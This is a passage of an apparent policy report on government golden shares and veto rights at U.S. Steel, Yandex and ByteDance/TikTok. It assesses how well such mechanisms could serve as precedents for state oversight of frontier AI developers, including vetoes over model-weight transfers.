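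A veto at Vale also would not have covered other companies, which owned most of Brazil's roughly 70 upstream tailings dams. International Business Times reports that after the collapse, Brazil banned new upstream dams and ordered the decommissioning of existing ones. These rules applied to every mining company, whether or not the government had a share in it.

A longer list of decisions requiring consent would have helped even less at Volkswagen. The supervisory board could have insisted on approving every new engine, but the executives would have presented laboratory results showing that the diesel met US limits. Executives who are breaking the law are unlikely to disclose it when they ask for consent. The researchers found the excess emissions because they measured the cars themselves.

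## U.S. Steel, 2025 to 2026: a veto over closing a plant

The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it more control over the company's operations than Brazil's gives it at Vale. The US share covers plant closures, investment, base pay and the supply of raw materials. In September 2025, three months after receiving the share, the government threatened to use it to keep an Illinois mill running, and the company dropped its plan to stop work there. A month earlier, an explosion at another U.S. Steel plant had killed two workers. The government seems not to have used the share to try to prevent the explosion or to investigate it.

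### How the government obtained the share

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel announced it would buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in cash and debt (Fortune, 2025). Because the buyer was foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviewed the purchase for national security risks. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, its members disagreed about which conditions would address those risks. They left the decision to President Joe Biden, who prohibited the purchase in January 2025.

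President Donald Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the purchase on 13 June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, still prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and keep complying with it. Companies accept conditions in such an agreement so that the government will allow a foreign investment. The sale closed on 18 June.

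The agreement is secret, and U.S. Steel published only a summary of the government's rights (Cooley, Carone and Liu, *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, 2025). In the week of the closing, the United Steelworkers union said it still did not know key parts of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). The company's charter is public and contains the vetoes. But it requires consent for any change to the charter except as Article XII of the secret agreement provides, so an outsider cannot tell which changes the company may make on its own.

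### What needs consent

U.S. Steel issued the government one share of a new class, Class G preferred stock. The law firm Cravath cites media reports that the government cannot sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it. The holder may appoint one director. The company's summary and accounts of the charter by S&P Global (2025) and Newsio (2025) show that U.S. Steel also needs consent to:

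- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- reduce, waive or delay a $10.8 billion investment programme
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close, idle or sell Granite City Works in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any of its other existing plants before 18 June 2035
- cut employees' base pay before the end of 2030
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business
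- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, with some exceptions

The company may still idle a plant temporarily or because of an act of God.

The deal also sets a minimum for U.S. Steel's average spot price, the price it charges for sales outside longer contracts. Over any six months, that average may not fall below 85 per cent of the average of a market index. S&P Global put the market price at $865 a short ton in late June 2025. If the index stayed there for six months, U.S. Steel would have to average at least $735. This rule covers everyday conduct, and officials can check it fairly easily by comparing two numbers. But it may not constrain the company much. Spot sales made up only 24 per cent of sales at its flat-rolled steel business in 2024 and 44 per cent at its mini mills, and an S&P Global analyst thought the existing contracts already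 made very low prices unlikely.

### Who gives consent

The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, the company needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee", according to the clause reproduced in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. At any other time it needs the consent of the CFIUS monitoring agencies, the Treasury and Commerce departments. Because Trump has the right only while in office, naming him mostly affects which part of the government decides, though The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* treats the arrangement as something different from a golden share. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the president's direct role was unique but might not matter much, since the agencies report to the president anyway.

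As a precaution, the companies used the charter to bar anyone affiliated with Ancora Holdings from exercising the veto as Trump's designee. Ancora, an investment firm, had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management earlier in 2025.

In a letter to the company's general counsel on 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, as the government's director. Both serve while they remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise. The letter cites a sixth version of the charter, but the terms made public in June came from the fifth, so some details may have changed.

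Trump wrote that the share enabled the president "to oversee U.S. Steel's activities", which overstates the power of one director and a list of vetoes. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) named seven directors that July, so Shapiro would be one of eight if nobody had left. A director can read board papers and ask questions, but at Vale directors learned little about the dams from such papers.

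### The threat over Granite City

Granite City Works, near St Louis, makes rolls of sheet steel for cars, construction, containers and pipes. U.S. Steel idled one of its two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, according to TTNews' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). By 2025 the plant was processing slabs that the company made elsewhere.

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the plant's roughly 800 workers that operations would stop in November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). The company wanted to concentrate processing at its mills in Pennsylvania and Indiana, but said it would not lay anyone off or cut their pay. The immediate threat was to production and the plant's future, although the *Harvard Law Review* article says that 800 employees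 would soon have been out of work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heard about the plan and called the chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to the newspaper's sources. Lutnick told CNBC that paying people at a plant that was not operating was "nonsense". On 19 September U.S. Steel said it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". It said it had found a solution but did not explain what it was.

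Three days later the White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". If so, Trump never had to formally refuse consent. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the White House's account. Other people had also been pressing the company, and Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress from Illinois, credited their pressure with the reversal. But the company changed its mind within days of Lutnick's call, so the threat was probably the main reason.

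It is less clear whether U.S. Steel needed consent at all. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of Nippon's commitments, while the company said it was complying fully. It might have argued that a plant with all its staff on the payroll was not idle, or was idle only temporarily. As at Portugal Telecom, the government got its way before any court had to decide what the list covered.

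### Idling a plant and running one

Stopping work at Granite City was in most respects a discrete event. Managers made a decision, set a date about two months ahead and told 800 people. Lutnick could find out about the decision and understand it without inspectors or engineers. The mill was still running, so the company could reverse the decision without hiring a new workforce or winning back customers. A threat made the following spring would probably have achieved less.

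How much an open mill produces depends on many smaller decisions. U.S. Steel promised to keep sending slabs but did not say how many. The published terms set no minimum output, number of shifts or standard of maintenance. As with Embraer's spare parts, production could dwindle without an announced end, and the government would have to argue from production figures about when the plant had in effect closed. The government also has limited time at Granite City, because the company may close that plant without asking from 18 June 2027, 21 months after the reversal.

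Production there has risen so far. On 4 December 2025, U. S. Steel (2025) announced that it had begun restarting one of the blast furnaces. By the end of March, the furnace was making steel and the company had hired about 400 people to support it, according to U. S. Steel (2026). The company attributed the restart to customer demand and ordinary business planning.

The government could not have used its veto to order the restart, because the furnace had been idle since 2023 and none of the listed matters that have been published covers a refusal to restart one. The veto may have helped indirectly. The processing mill had to stay open and needed slabs, which perhaps made producing them on site more attractive. But a recovery in demand could explain the restart on its own.

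Most of the listed matters require U.S. Steel to keep doing something it already does, such as running plants or paying wages. Many worries about frontier AI developers concern new activities, or existing ones done carelessly. Granite City is therefore better evidence that a government can stop a company from shutting something down than that it could control how an AI developer trains a model.

### Can a veto make Nippon invest?

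Nippon promised to invest nearly $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. Since the company cannot reduce or delay this programme without consent, the veto comes close to an order to invest. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier CFIUS case that required capital spending.

Two days before the sale closed, Bauerle Danzman (2025), a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, asked in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?* what would happen if Nippon invested less without permission. She thought the government would have relatively weak means of enforcement, especially if Nippon were in financial trouble. In her view, the government would have extraordinary control over strategic decisions but no part in day-to-day operations.

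The charter gives her doubts some support. It voids any act or transaction made without the required consent, but if Nippon fails to spend money, there may be no act for a court to cancel. The government would have to rely on the national security agreement instead. The *Harvard Law Review* article points out that the CFIUS statute makes such agreements enforceable, and Trump's order permits the purchase only while the companies comply.

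In an extreme case, the government could presumably try to make Nippon sell U.S. Steel. That would be a drastic response to a furnace repair that was a year late, and in a weak steel market it might be hard to find a buyer who would invest more than Nippon.

Bauerle Danzman's question remains open after Granite City, because keeping one mill supplied with slabs is a much smaller demand than finding $11 billion in a bad year. The investment programme still has about two years left. Burritt told Congress about a new hot strip mill in Pennsylvania and a major blast furnace repair in Indiana (Burritt 2026), so the company is at least carrying out large projects.

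### The explosion at Clairton

On 11 August 2025 an explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, killed two workers and injured at least ten others. The plant bakes coal into coke, a fuel for blast furnaces, and the process gives off flammable gas. U.S. Steel initially said that a gas valve failed while workers were flushing it before planned maintenance, and that the escaping gas ignited.

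Two federal bodies opened investigations, and neither needed the golden share to do its work. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board looks for the causes of industrial accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law and can inspect a plant, impose fines and require the employer to correct a hazard.

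The government had held the share for less than eight weeks and had not yet appointed its director. An earlier appointment would probably have made little difference. Flushing valves is routine maintenance, and the published list of matters that need the president's consent does not include maintenance or workplace safety, so nobody would have asked for it. To prevent the accident, somebody would have needed to know how the workers were going to flush the valve and why this was dangerous.

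As at Vale, the vetoes could even hinder safety. If U.S. Steel wanted to permanently close part of an old plant before 2035 because it was too dangerous to operate, the company might need the government's consent. The exception for temporary idling reduces this problem, since the company can presumably stop work for repairs.

Continuous oversight did not prevent the Clairton explosion either. OSHA already had the power to inspect the plant, but it does not keep inspectors at every factory, so it has to choose the right places to visit and spot the hazard when it gets there. Still, OSHA can look for dangerous practices before an accident and order changes, and the golden share does not provide that authority.

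### The union's negotiations in 2026

The government does not appear to have publicly threatened another veto at U.S. Steel since Granite City. It may have done so privately, but the company does not discuss its conversations with the administration. In 2026 the share had a more visible effect on the United Steelworkers' negotiations for a new contract.

Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said the union started with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. The effect might extend to a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, because the union was negotiating with both companies, and when one settles, the other usually accepts similar terms. But labour experts thought U.S. Steel might be more reluctant to raise wages because it could not easily cut investment if business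 declined.

The share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants inside the United States. That possibility had been one of the union's main objections to the purchase. The company is expanding one of these plants, Big River in Arkansas, and could gradually shift orders there from its older mills without closing a plant or moving jobs abroad.

In November 2026 the union announced an agreement in which U.S. Steel committed $4.5 billion to union-represented plants, including "significant safety improvements", according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). Some of this may overlap with the investment Nippon had already promised. But the union secured commitments to particular plants and to safety, and the government could not use its veto to demand either. A union can threaten to strike until a company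 agrees to something new. The government had similar leverage in June 2025, when it obtained the $11 billion promise, because it could still block the purchase.

### The case for more golden shares

The *Harvard Law Review* article welcomes the share as a new national security tool. It argues that many of the terms were already common in CFIUS agreements, and Plotinsky made much the same point to S&P Global. CFIUS has previously required companies to keep operations in the United States, continue supplying the government and accept a CFIUS-approved director. The article finds two advantages in adding a share.

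U.S. Steel probably does not owe the government, as a shareholder, the kind of loyalty an agent owes a principal. That loyalty would require the company to put the national interest before its own when the government uses its veto. Delaware law, which governs U.S. Steel, generally treats the special rights of preferred shares as contractual, so directors must respect the veto but need not otherwise run the company for the government's benefit. The company kept Granite City running after a threat, but it had not considered its plan to stop operations there disloyal.

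The article's other argument, about flexibility, is stronger. Ordinary CFIUS agreements usually set fixed prohibitions, which may become unsuitable when markets or threats change. With a veto, the company can explain why it wants to take an action, and the government can allow it. If demand for steel collapsed, for example, officials could allow one plant to close to save another. Under a fixed ban, they would have to renegotiate the agreement.

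The same flexibility makes the government's decisions harder to predict. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president without a consistent commitment to unions. The public also does not know what U.S. Steel offered or received in its conversation with the administration about Granite City. The minister in the Belgian pipeline case, by contrast, had to give reasons that a court could review.

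American courts have less room to intervene, because under the CFIUS statute they cannot review the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. They can hear constitutional challenges, and in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a company must be able to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. But that case concerned an order against a purchase, so it is less certain what U.S. Steel could demand if the president refused to let it close a mill.

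Even according to the *Harvard Law Review* article, golden shares are likely to be the right answer only rarely. A continuing government role may not make a very dangerous purchase safe, and the prospect of that role may drive away an investor whose purchase poses little danger. Bauerle Danzman also worried about driving investors away. She wanted CFIUS to explain when it would ask for a golden share, because investors might otherwise expect one in any important foreign purchase.

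The Trump administration has also bought ordinary stakes in companies. By September 2025 it had agreed to an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel, Paoli notes, and proposals have since followed for government stakes in AI companies. Unlike the share in U.S. Steel, such a stake gains value when the company does well, which gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

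## Yandex, 2019 to 2024: a veto over transfers of technology and user data

In 2019 the Russian internet company Yandex agreed to give a new body, the Public Interest Foundation, a veto over certain transfers of its technology and of Russian users' data. The veto covered software, databases and know-how, which makes it the closest precedent for a veto over the transfer of model weights. The foundation appears never to have formally blocked a transfer. The veto did not prevent part of Yandex's source code from leaking in January 2023, because nobody sought consent for the leak.

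### Why Yandex replaced Sberbank's golden share

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and ride-hailing service. Until 2024 its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch and had its main listing on Nasdaq. From 2009 the state-owned bank Sberbank held a golden share, which let it stop any single investor from acquiring 25 per cent of the company. According to *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* (Stanovaya, 2019), Yandex had to sell Sberbank this share as protection against the merger plans of Alisher Usmanov, a businessman close to President Vladimir Putin.

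By 2019 the security services no longer thought Sberbank's veto was enough, because Yandex held so much data on Russian citizens. Succession was also a problem. Arkady Volozh, the founder and chief executive, had 49.2 per cent of the votes through a special class of shares. *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* (Aris, 2019) explains that if he died, those shares would turn into ordinary ones and control could pass to the public shareholders, most of them American. Sberbank's veto would probably not have prevented this, since no single investor needed to cross 25 per cent. Sberbank had also become a competitor by investing in Yandex's rival Mail.ru.

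In July 2019 a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, proposed a 20 per cent limit on foreign ownership of important internet companies. Cordell (2019) describes Yandex's restructuring that November as a direct response to its disagreements with the government. Volozh told staff that he wanted to keep management in Yandex's own hands, reassure foreign investors and defend national interests. ITMO News reported that he called the foundation a "golden share 2.0", which would guarantee that neither a foreign investor nor a Russian business group could buy the company. According to Stanovaya, Putin personally approved the plan. Gorelkin withdrew his bill within hours of the announcement.

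### Who controlled the foundation

The Public Interest Foundation's board had eleven seats. Five went to Russian universities, three to Yandex managers, and one each to a business association, a business school and the endowment of a Moscow school. The foundation's *Charter* barred civil servants, party officials and employees of state-controlled companies from the eight outside seats.

The foundation could approve a large shareholding, or a transaction that Yandex's own committee had not cleared, only if all five university members and at least one other member agreed, so any one of the five could block either. Meduza's *‘So we aren’t shaken’* cites a report in the newspaper *Vedomosti* that the presidential administration was to select these academics, although the government did not formally hold the share.

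The foundation's first two nominees to Yandex's board had state connections too. Alexei Komissarov was a close ally of Sergey Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official in charge of domestic policy, and Alexei Yakovitsky ran the investment bank of the state-owned VTB. It seems fair to treat the foundation as acting for the state, at least on the matters it could veto.

### What needed consent

The foundation's golden share let it block any investor, or group of investors acting together, from accumulating 10 per cent of Yandex. The company also needed the foundation's approval to sell substantially all of its assets. The foundation nominated two of the parent company's twelve directors, and one of these two had a say in nominating four others.

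The two directors also sat with the chief executive on a new Public Interest Committee. Yandex (2019) listed four matters for it to oversee:

- the sale or transfer of material intellectual property
- the sale or transfer of Russian users' personal data to non-Russians
- changes to Yandex's internal policies on protecting that data
- agreements with foreign states or intergovernmental organisations

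Yandex's *Public Interest Committee Charter* (2019) required the committee to act unanimously. The full board could reject the committee's recommendation only if both of the foundation's directors, or the foundation itself, agreed. If the committee did nothing for ten business days, the board could proceed only with the foundation's approval, so silence did not count as consent, as with a sale of Rolls-Royce's submarine business.

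The committee could also investigate, question employees and hire advisers at Yandex's expense, but only on the listed matters. Similar powers might have helped at Vale and Volkswagen, where the state's representatives depended on what managers told them.

The veto over intellectual property covered sales and licences of software, databases and know-how. But the company apparently needed consent only if a transfer would limit its ability to use the technology in Russia, and deals in the ordinary course of business were exempt. That wording fits an exclusive licence, which limits the seller's own use of the technology. If Yandex sold a foreign company a copy of its software and kept using the original, it probably needed no consent under this item. A veto over model weights with the same wording would therefore miss many transfers. The drafters seem to have worried more about Russia losing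 a technology than about a foreign company gaining it.

The rules were stricter for data. The committee had to consider any transaction or other action that would give outside foreign companies direct access to Russian users' personal data, even if Yandex kept its own copy. Access that Yandex's data policies already allowed was exempt, which explains why the committee also had to consider changes to those policies.

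The item on data policies came closest to governing everyday conduct, since the policies included procedures for storing data. The foundation's directors could use it to stop Yandex from relaxing its rules, but not to make employees follow them.

### The power to replace a manager

The foundation also received a 0.001 per cent stake in Yandex LLC, the main Russian operating company. The stake had a face value of 166.05 roubles and allowed the foundation to temporarily replace Yandex LLC's general director.

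One ground for removing the director was a listed transaction that went ahead without consent. The foundation first had to notify the company, which then had 60 days to obtain approval, cancel the transaction or challenge it in court. If the company did none of these, the foundation could install an interim director, who had another 60 days to remedy the violation. If the violation concerned national security, the foundation could set a deadline as short as seven days. In either case all five university members had to agree, so any one of them could prevent a removal.

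The interim director had to come from a list that the parent's board had drawn up with the agreement of the foundation's two directors. Under Yandex's *Board Rules* (2019), the previous director normally got the job back afterwards. At least one of the foundation's directors had to support the choice of a permanent general director. But if the foundation's directors had turned down the board's candidates five times, the other directors could appoint someone with a larger majority, so the foundation could not keep rejecting candidates until it got the one it wanted.

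An interim director could do things a veto holder cannot, such as cancel a contract or restore an old data policy. Sixty days is a long time for technology and data, though. A buyer can return a patent, but Yandex could hardly have checked that a buyer had deleted every copy of a database.

When Yandex announced the plan, it said that the foundation would not have "any other control over Yandex's business and operations". But in its annual report for 2022, Yandex warned investors that some of the foundation's rights were "not precisely defined" and that the foundation might interpret them broadly. The company also thought that the foundation's directors, together with the four whose nomination they could influence, might deadlock the board on matters such as the budget.

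### The sale of the Russian business

No formal refusal by the foundation or the committee is publicly known. The veto may still have had some effect, because Yandex could have dropped or changed a plan once it knew the foundation's directors objected. They held two of the committee's three seats, so most disagreements would probably have ended in private.

The largest transaction to come before the foundation followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares, and the European Union sanctioned Volozh and his deputy, who both resigned. Komissarov, one of the foundation's directors, left the board in March 2023 after he too came under foreign sanctions.

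In February 2024 Yandex N.V., the group's Dutch parent company, agreed to sell its businesses in Russia and some neighbouring markets for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. Those businesses brought in more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue. The buyers were senior managers of the Russian business and four investors, including a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. Yandex N.V. kept four international businesses, which worked on AI computing, data for training AI models, self-driving vehicles and technical education.

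The sale needed the foundation's approval, which Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024) said the foundation intended to give. The foundation had little reason to refuse, since the sale moved ownership to Russia and left the technology there. The international businesses received only temporary licences, ending in 2024, to use what the Russian business had developed. For five years the Dutch company also could not compete with the Russian business or hire its employees. The foundation may have helped secure these terms, but any buyer would have wanted something similar.

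The foundation could veto transactions involving know-how, but it could not stop engineers from emigrating. The businesses that stayed with the Dutch company had about 1,300 employees, many of whom had moved abroad since February 2022, and the company described this team as its core intellectual property.

Other parts of the Russian state had more influence over the terms. A government commission had to approve the sale unanimously, and its members came from the presidential administration, the central bank and the economy and finance ministries. The president also had to consent, because the group included a bank. The commission required sellers from countries that Russia considered unfriendly to accept no more than half the appraised value. It could also set targets for the buyer, such as keeping employees, technical resources and the main lines of business. A veto holder can ask for such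 promises in return for its consent, but the commission's guidelines let it require them.

The government could also take over a company. In 2023 it placed the Russian operations of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under temporary state management while their owners were trying to sell them. Yandex told its shareholders that something similar might happen to it if its own sale failed. With these powers, the state could probably have kept Yandex's Russian business at home without the foundation.

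The foundation gave up its share in the Dutch company without payment, but it was to receive a golden share in the new Russian parent, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. A fund for Yandex's managers would hold a second special share with its own vetoes. The sale went ahead in 2024.

### Pressure on news and search

None of the foundation's listed matters concerned the content of Yandex's search results or news service. The government had been influencing those for years by other means. In 2014 Putin hinted that Americans were secretly influencing Yandex, and politicians with ties to the security services accused it of promoting the opposition. One asked prosecutors to investigate the company for "digital aggression". Stanovaya writes that Yandex responded by excluding material critical of the government from some of its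 services. She also says the central bank pushed Yandex's payment service to close accounts that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was using to raise money, though the bank denied interfering. In her view, the news and payment services were already doing what the government wanted when the negotiations over the foundation began.

Legislation also gave the state direct control over content. Yandex explained in its report for 2022 that the authorities could block extremist material without notice or prior court review. They could also block a website for disrespectful statements about the state. Yandex risked having its own sites blocked if it failed to find and delete prohibited material in time, and executives could go to prison for ignoring certain removal orders.

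Yandex insisted that it had never exercised editorial control over its search results and that users could find anything legally accessible in their location. Even if that is right, the government could change what users found by changing the law, which did not require a share in Yandex.

The foundation did not protect Yandex from new ownership laws either, although that was one of the main reasons for creating it. A law that took effect in March 2023 allowed only Russian citizens without a second nationality to control online classified-advertising services. Yandex's service did not comply, and the company said it might have to restructure control of the business.

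### The source code leak

In January 2023 Yandex found fragments of its source code in public. It described the leak as a partial archive of its repository, where programmers store the company's code. Yandex said the fragments were outdated or had never been used, and that it had found no evidence of harm to its services or users' personal information.

The leak embarrassed Yandex partly because the code showed that staff had manually changed search filters. The company said the staff were fixing faults and removing material such as child pornography, and that the disclosures had given people the mistaken impression that it was manipulating its results.

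The committee could consider a transfer only if somebody at Yandex proposed one. Yandex warned in its report that its security might fail because of an employee's mistake or misconduct, a system error or an outside attack. Nobody would have asked for consent in any of these cases. There was also no contract to cancel, so the 60-day procedure for undoing a transaction could not be used. Even if the leak had counted as a transfer, the veto over intellectual property would probably not have applied, because Yandex could still use the code in Russia.

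The foundation might have tried to treat a more serious leak as a matter of national security and replace the general director, but a new director could not have recalled the files.

An earlier leak, which Yandex discovered in March 2022, exposed customer records from its food-delivery service, Yandex Eats. The foundation was supposed to protect this kind of information, and some customers went to court for compensation. The committee could presumably have investigated whether the company's data policies were adequate, but to prevent such leaks Yandex relied on its security staff, regular audits, authorised attempts to break into its systems, and rewards for outsiders who reported flaws.

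## ByteDance and TikTok: a state director in Beijing and a monitoring contract in Washington

Yandex's foundation had no say over what the company's news and search services showed people. Two governments have tried to get such a say at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok. In April 2021 a Chinese state-owned firm took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary, with a board seat and a veto over the choice of its chief censor. In 2022 TikTok offered the US government a contract under which outsiders would inspect its software and officials could suspend the service. The government turned it down because it did not think it could check whether TikTok was complying.

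### One per cent and a director

China's version of the golden share is the special management share. President Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024). A state fund would take a small stake in a large media company, which could then raise private money without the government losing its influence. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article carried by the NZ Herald. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), ordered online news services to adopt the system.

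The firm that invested in ByteDance belonged to a fund controlled by the CAC, the national broadcaster and the Beijing city government's investment arm, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reports that the firm paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000. That was 1 per cent of the 200 million yuan to which the subsidiary was raising its registered capital, so ByteDance presumably had reasons other than money for agreeing.

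The Financial Times saw the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, which let the state investor name one of three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu has a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

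His rights over content are stronger. The subsidiary needs his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who oversees censorship on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. He can also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair, and he can call a board meeting whenever he wants.

The veto over the editor affects daily conduct more than anything on Vale's list, because the editor makes decisions all the time. An editor who owes the job partly to Wu has good reason to consider what he would want, even though no individual post needs his consent. ByteDance also could not easily dismiss an editor who was stricter than it liked.

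There seems to be no public record of a specific post or policy changing because of Wu. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and Sina, which runs the social network Weibo, gave the government vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say over content. The terms may differ between companies. Kuaishou, a rival video platform, said in 2022 that its 1 per cent state shareholder had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites.

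The extent of Wu's influence outside China is also uncertain. According to BusinessLIVE's source, ByteDance negotiated to put the stake in its Beijing subsidiary instead of the holding company that owns TikTok. ByteDance says the subsidiary has no input into its global operations. But Sayari cites media reports that the government took the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after the first Trump administration tried to force a sale.

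The Chinese government did not need a share in a different subsidiary to stop a transfer of the algorithm, and using one would have been awkward. US officials told a court that Chinese law would not let ByteDance export the software's source code, the instructions that programmers write. CBS News reported that the Chinese government also vowed to block any sale of the algorithm. An export rule can stop a transfer from any part of a corporate group, whether or not the state has a director there.

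### The regulators' power before 2021

Chinese regulators had already shown that they could change ByteDance's content without owning any of the company. In April 2018 state media attacked ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, for lax controls, and a regulator announced "rectification measures" against Toutiao and Kuaishou, according to the China Media Project. The authorities also made Chinese app stores temporarily remove Toutiao and another ByteDance app.

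ByteDance permanently closed the second app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology that the China Media Project compares to a political self-confession. The company promised to hire 4,000 more people to monitor and censor content, bringing the total to 10,000, and invited government representatives to supervise its platforms. The state acquired its 1 per cent stake three years later.

The state's power as a regulator probably also explains how it got the share. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that the subsidiary held some of the licences for Toutiao and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Angela Xiao Wu argues in an essay summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) that private platforms gave the state some decision-making powers to obtain news content, which they needed for their business. A company that depended on the state for licences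 and news content could hardly refuse to sell it 1 per cent.

Still, companies have bargained over who holds their special shares, which they would have had little reason to do if the shares were only symbolic. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, wanted a government body from its home city of Shenzhen to hold its special shares instead of the CAC's fund. Executives at the streaming service Bilibili were pushing for a Shanghai body, according to the Financial Times.

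Most likely, the pressure on ByteDance comes mainly from the regulators, and the share gives the state access inside the company. In 2018 the authorities punished ByteDance for material it had already published. As a director, Wu can learn about plans earlier and raise objections with the editor before anything appears. He can do this mainly because ByteDance knows what the regulators could do if it ignored him.

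### R Street's argument about small stakes

The American think tank R Street argues that a government with a small stake in a company can have control far out of proportion to that stake. It was responding to proposals for government stakes in AI companies, including OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent. In its view, a government that is both shareholder and regulator escapes the usual checks on political interference, and officials start putting political aims ahead of commercial and technical judgment. It cites the threat over U.S. Steel's Illinois mill as a recent example.

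R Street's main cases are European. It blames Germany's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the company's slow investment in broadband. After production problems delayed Airbus's A380 airliner, the French president and German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent, and then blocked a resolution to keep one vote per share.

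These governments held much more than 1 per cent, and the Renault case does not support the argument very well. France got its way by buying more shares and voting them, which it would not have needed to do if informal pressure had been enough.

ByteDance, which R Street does not discuss, is a better example of why the size of a stake is a poor measure of control. For 1 per cent of the capital, the Chinese state received a third of the board seats and a veto over the editor. But the bylaws grant those powers explicitly, so they are weaker evidence that a stake gives a government influence beyond its written rights. The clearest example of unwritten influence at ByteDance is from 2018, when the state had no stake.

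Volkswagen is harder to fit into the argument, because Lower Saxony did not learn about the emissions software through its stake or board seats. Informal influence works best on things officials can already see. R Street's worry that political pressure would shape AI models' output seems reasonable, because an official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can call the chief executive. But the official could not object to a risky training method without knowing about it.

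### What TikTok offered the US government

ByteDance bought the American video app Musical.ly in 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the following year. After a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance in August 2020 to sell TikTok's US business. The Biden administration tried to negotiate instead. Officials mainly feared that the Chinese government would obtain the data of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users and secretly influence which videos they saw.

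On 23 August 2022 TikTok submitted its final draft of a national security agreement, a 90-page document according to the petition that TikTok (2024) later filed in court. The main terms appear in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) and in the sworn statements collected in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024):

- A separate unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the US service and protect users' data. The government would approve its senior managers and its three directors, who could have no ties to ByteDance.
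- The American technology company Oracle would store the data, inspect the source code and, with the new unit, control which versions went into use.
- An independent inspector would check the code review, while a monitor and two auditors would check compliance more generally. TikTok would pay them, but the government would have to approve them and would receive their reports.
- The government could impose fines and, for certain violations, suspend the service.

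Under the draft, ByteDance would still write the code, and TikTok U.S. Data Security would remain a subsidiary. But the draft went much further into daily operations than the U.S. Steel agreement and came close to continuous oversight by contract.

TikTok carried out some of the measures without waiting for a signature and said it had spent more than $2 billion on them. In March 2023 the government told the company that the draft was inadequate and that ByteDance would have to sell.

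### Two billion lines of code

David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained the decision in a statement to the court. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines. By Newman's figures, Windows has about 50 million and Zoom has 10 million. Oracle estimated that reviewing TikTok's code would take it three years even if nobody changed the code, and ByteDance was changing it regularly.

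Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and gave evidence for TikTok, called the comparison misleading. The 2 billion lines included the software on TikTok's servers as well as the phone app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1 per cent of the total. Simkins had designed code reviews for systems at least as large, and thought the structure of the code mattered more than its length.

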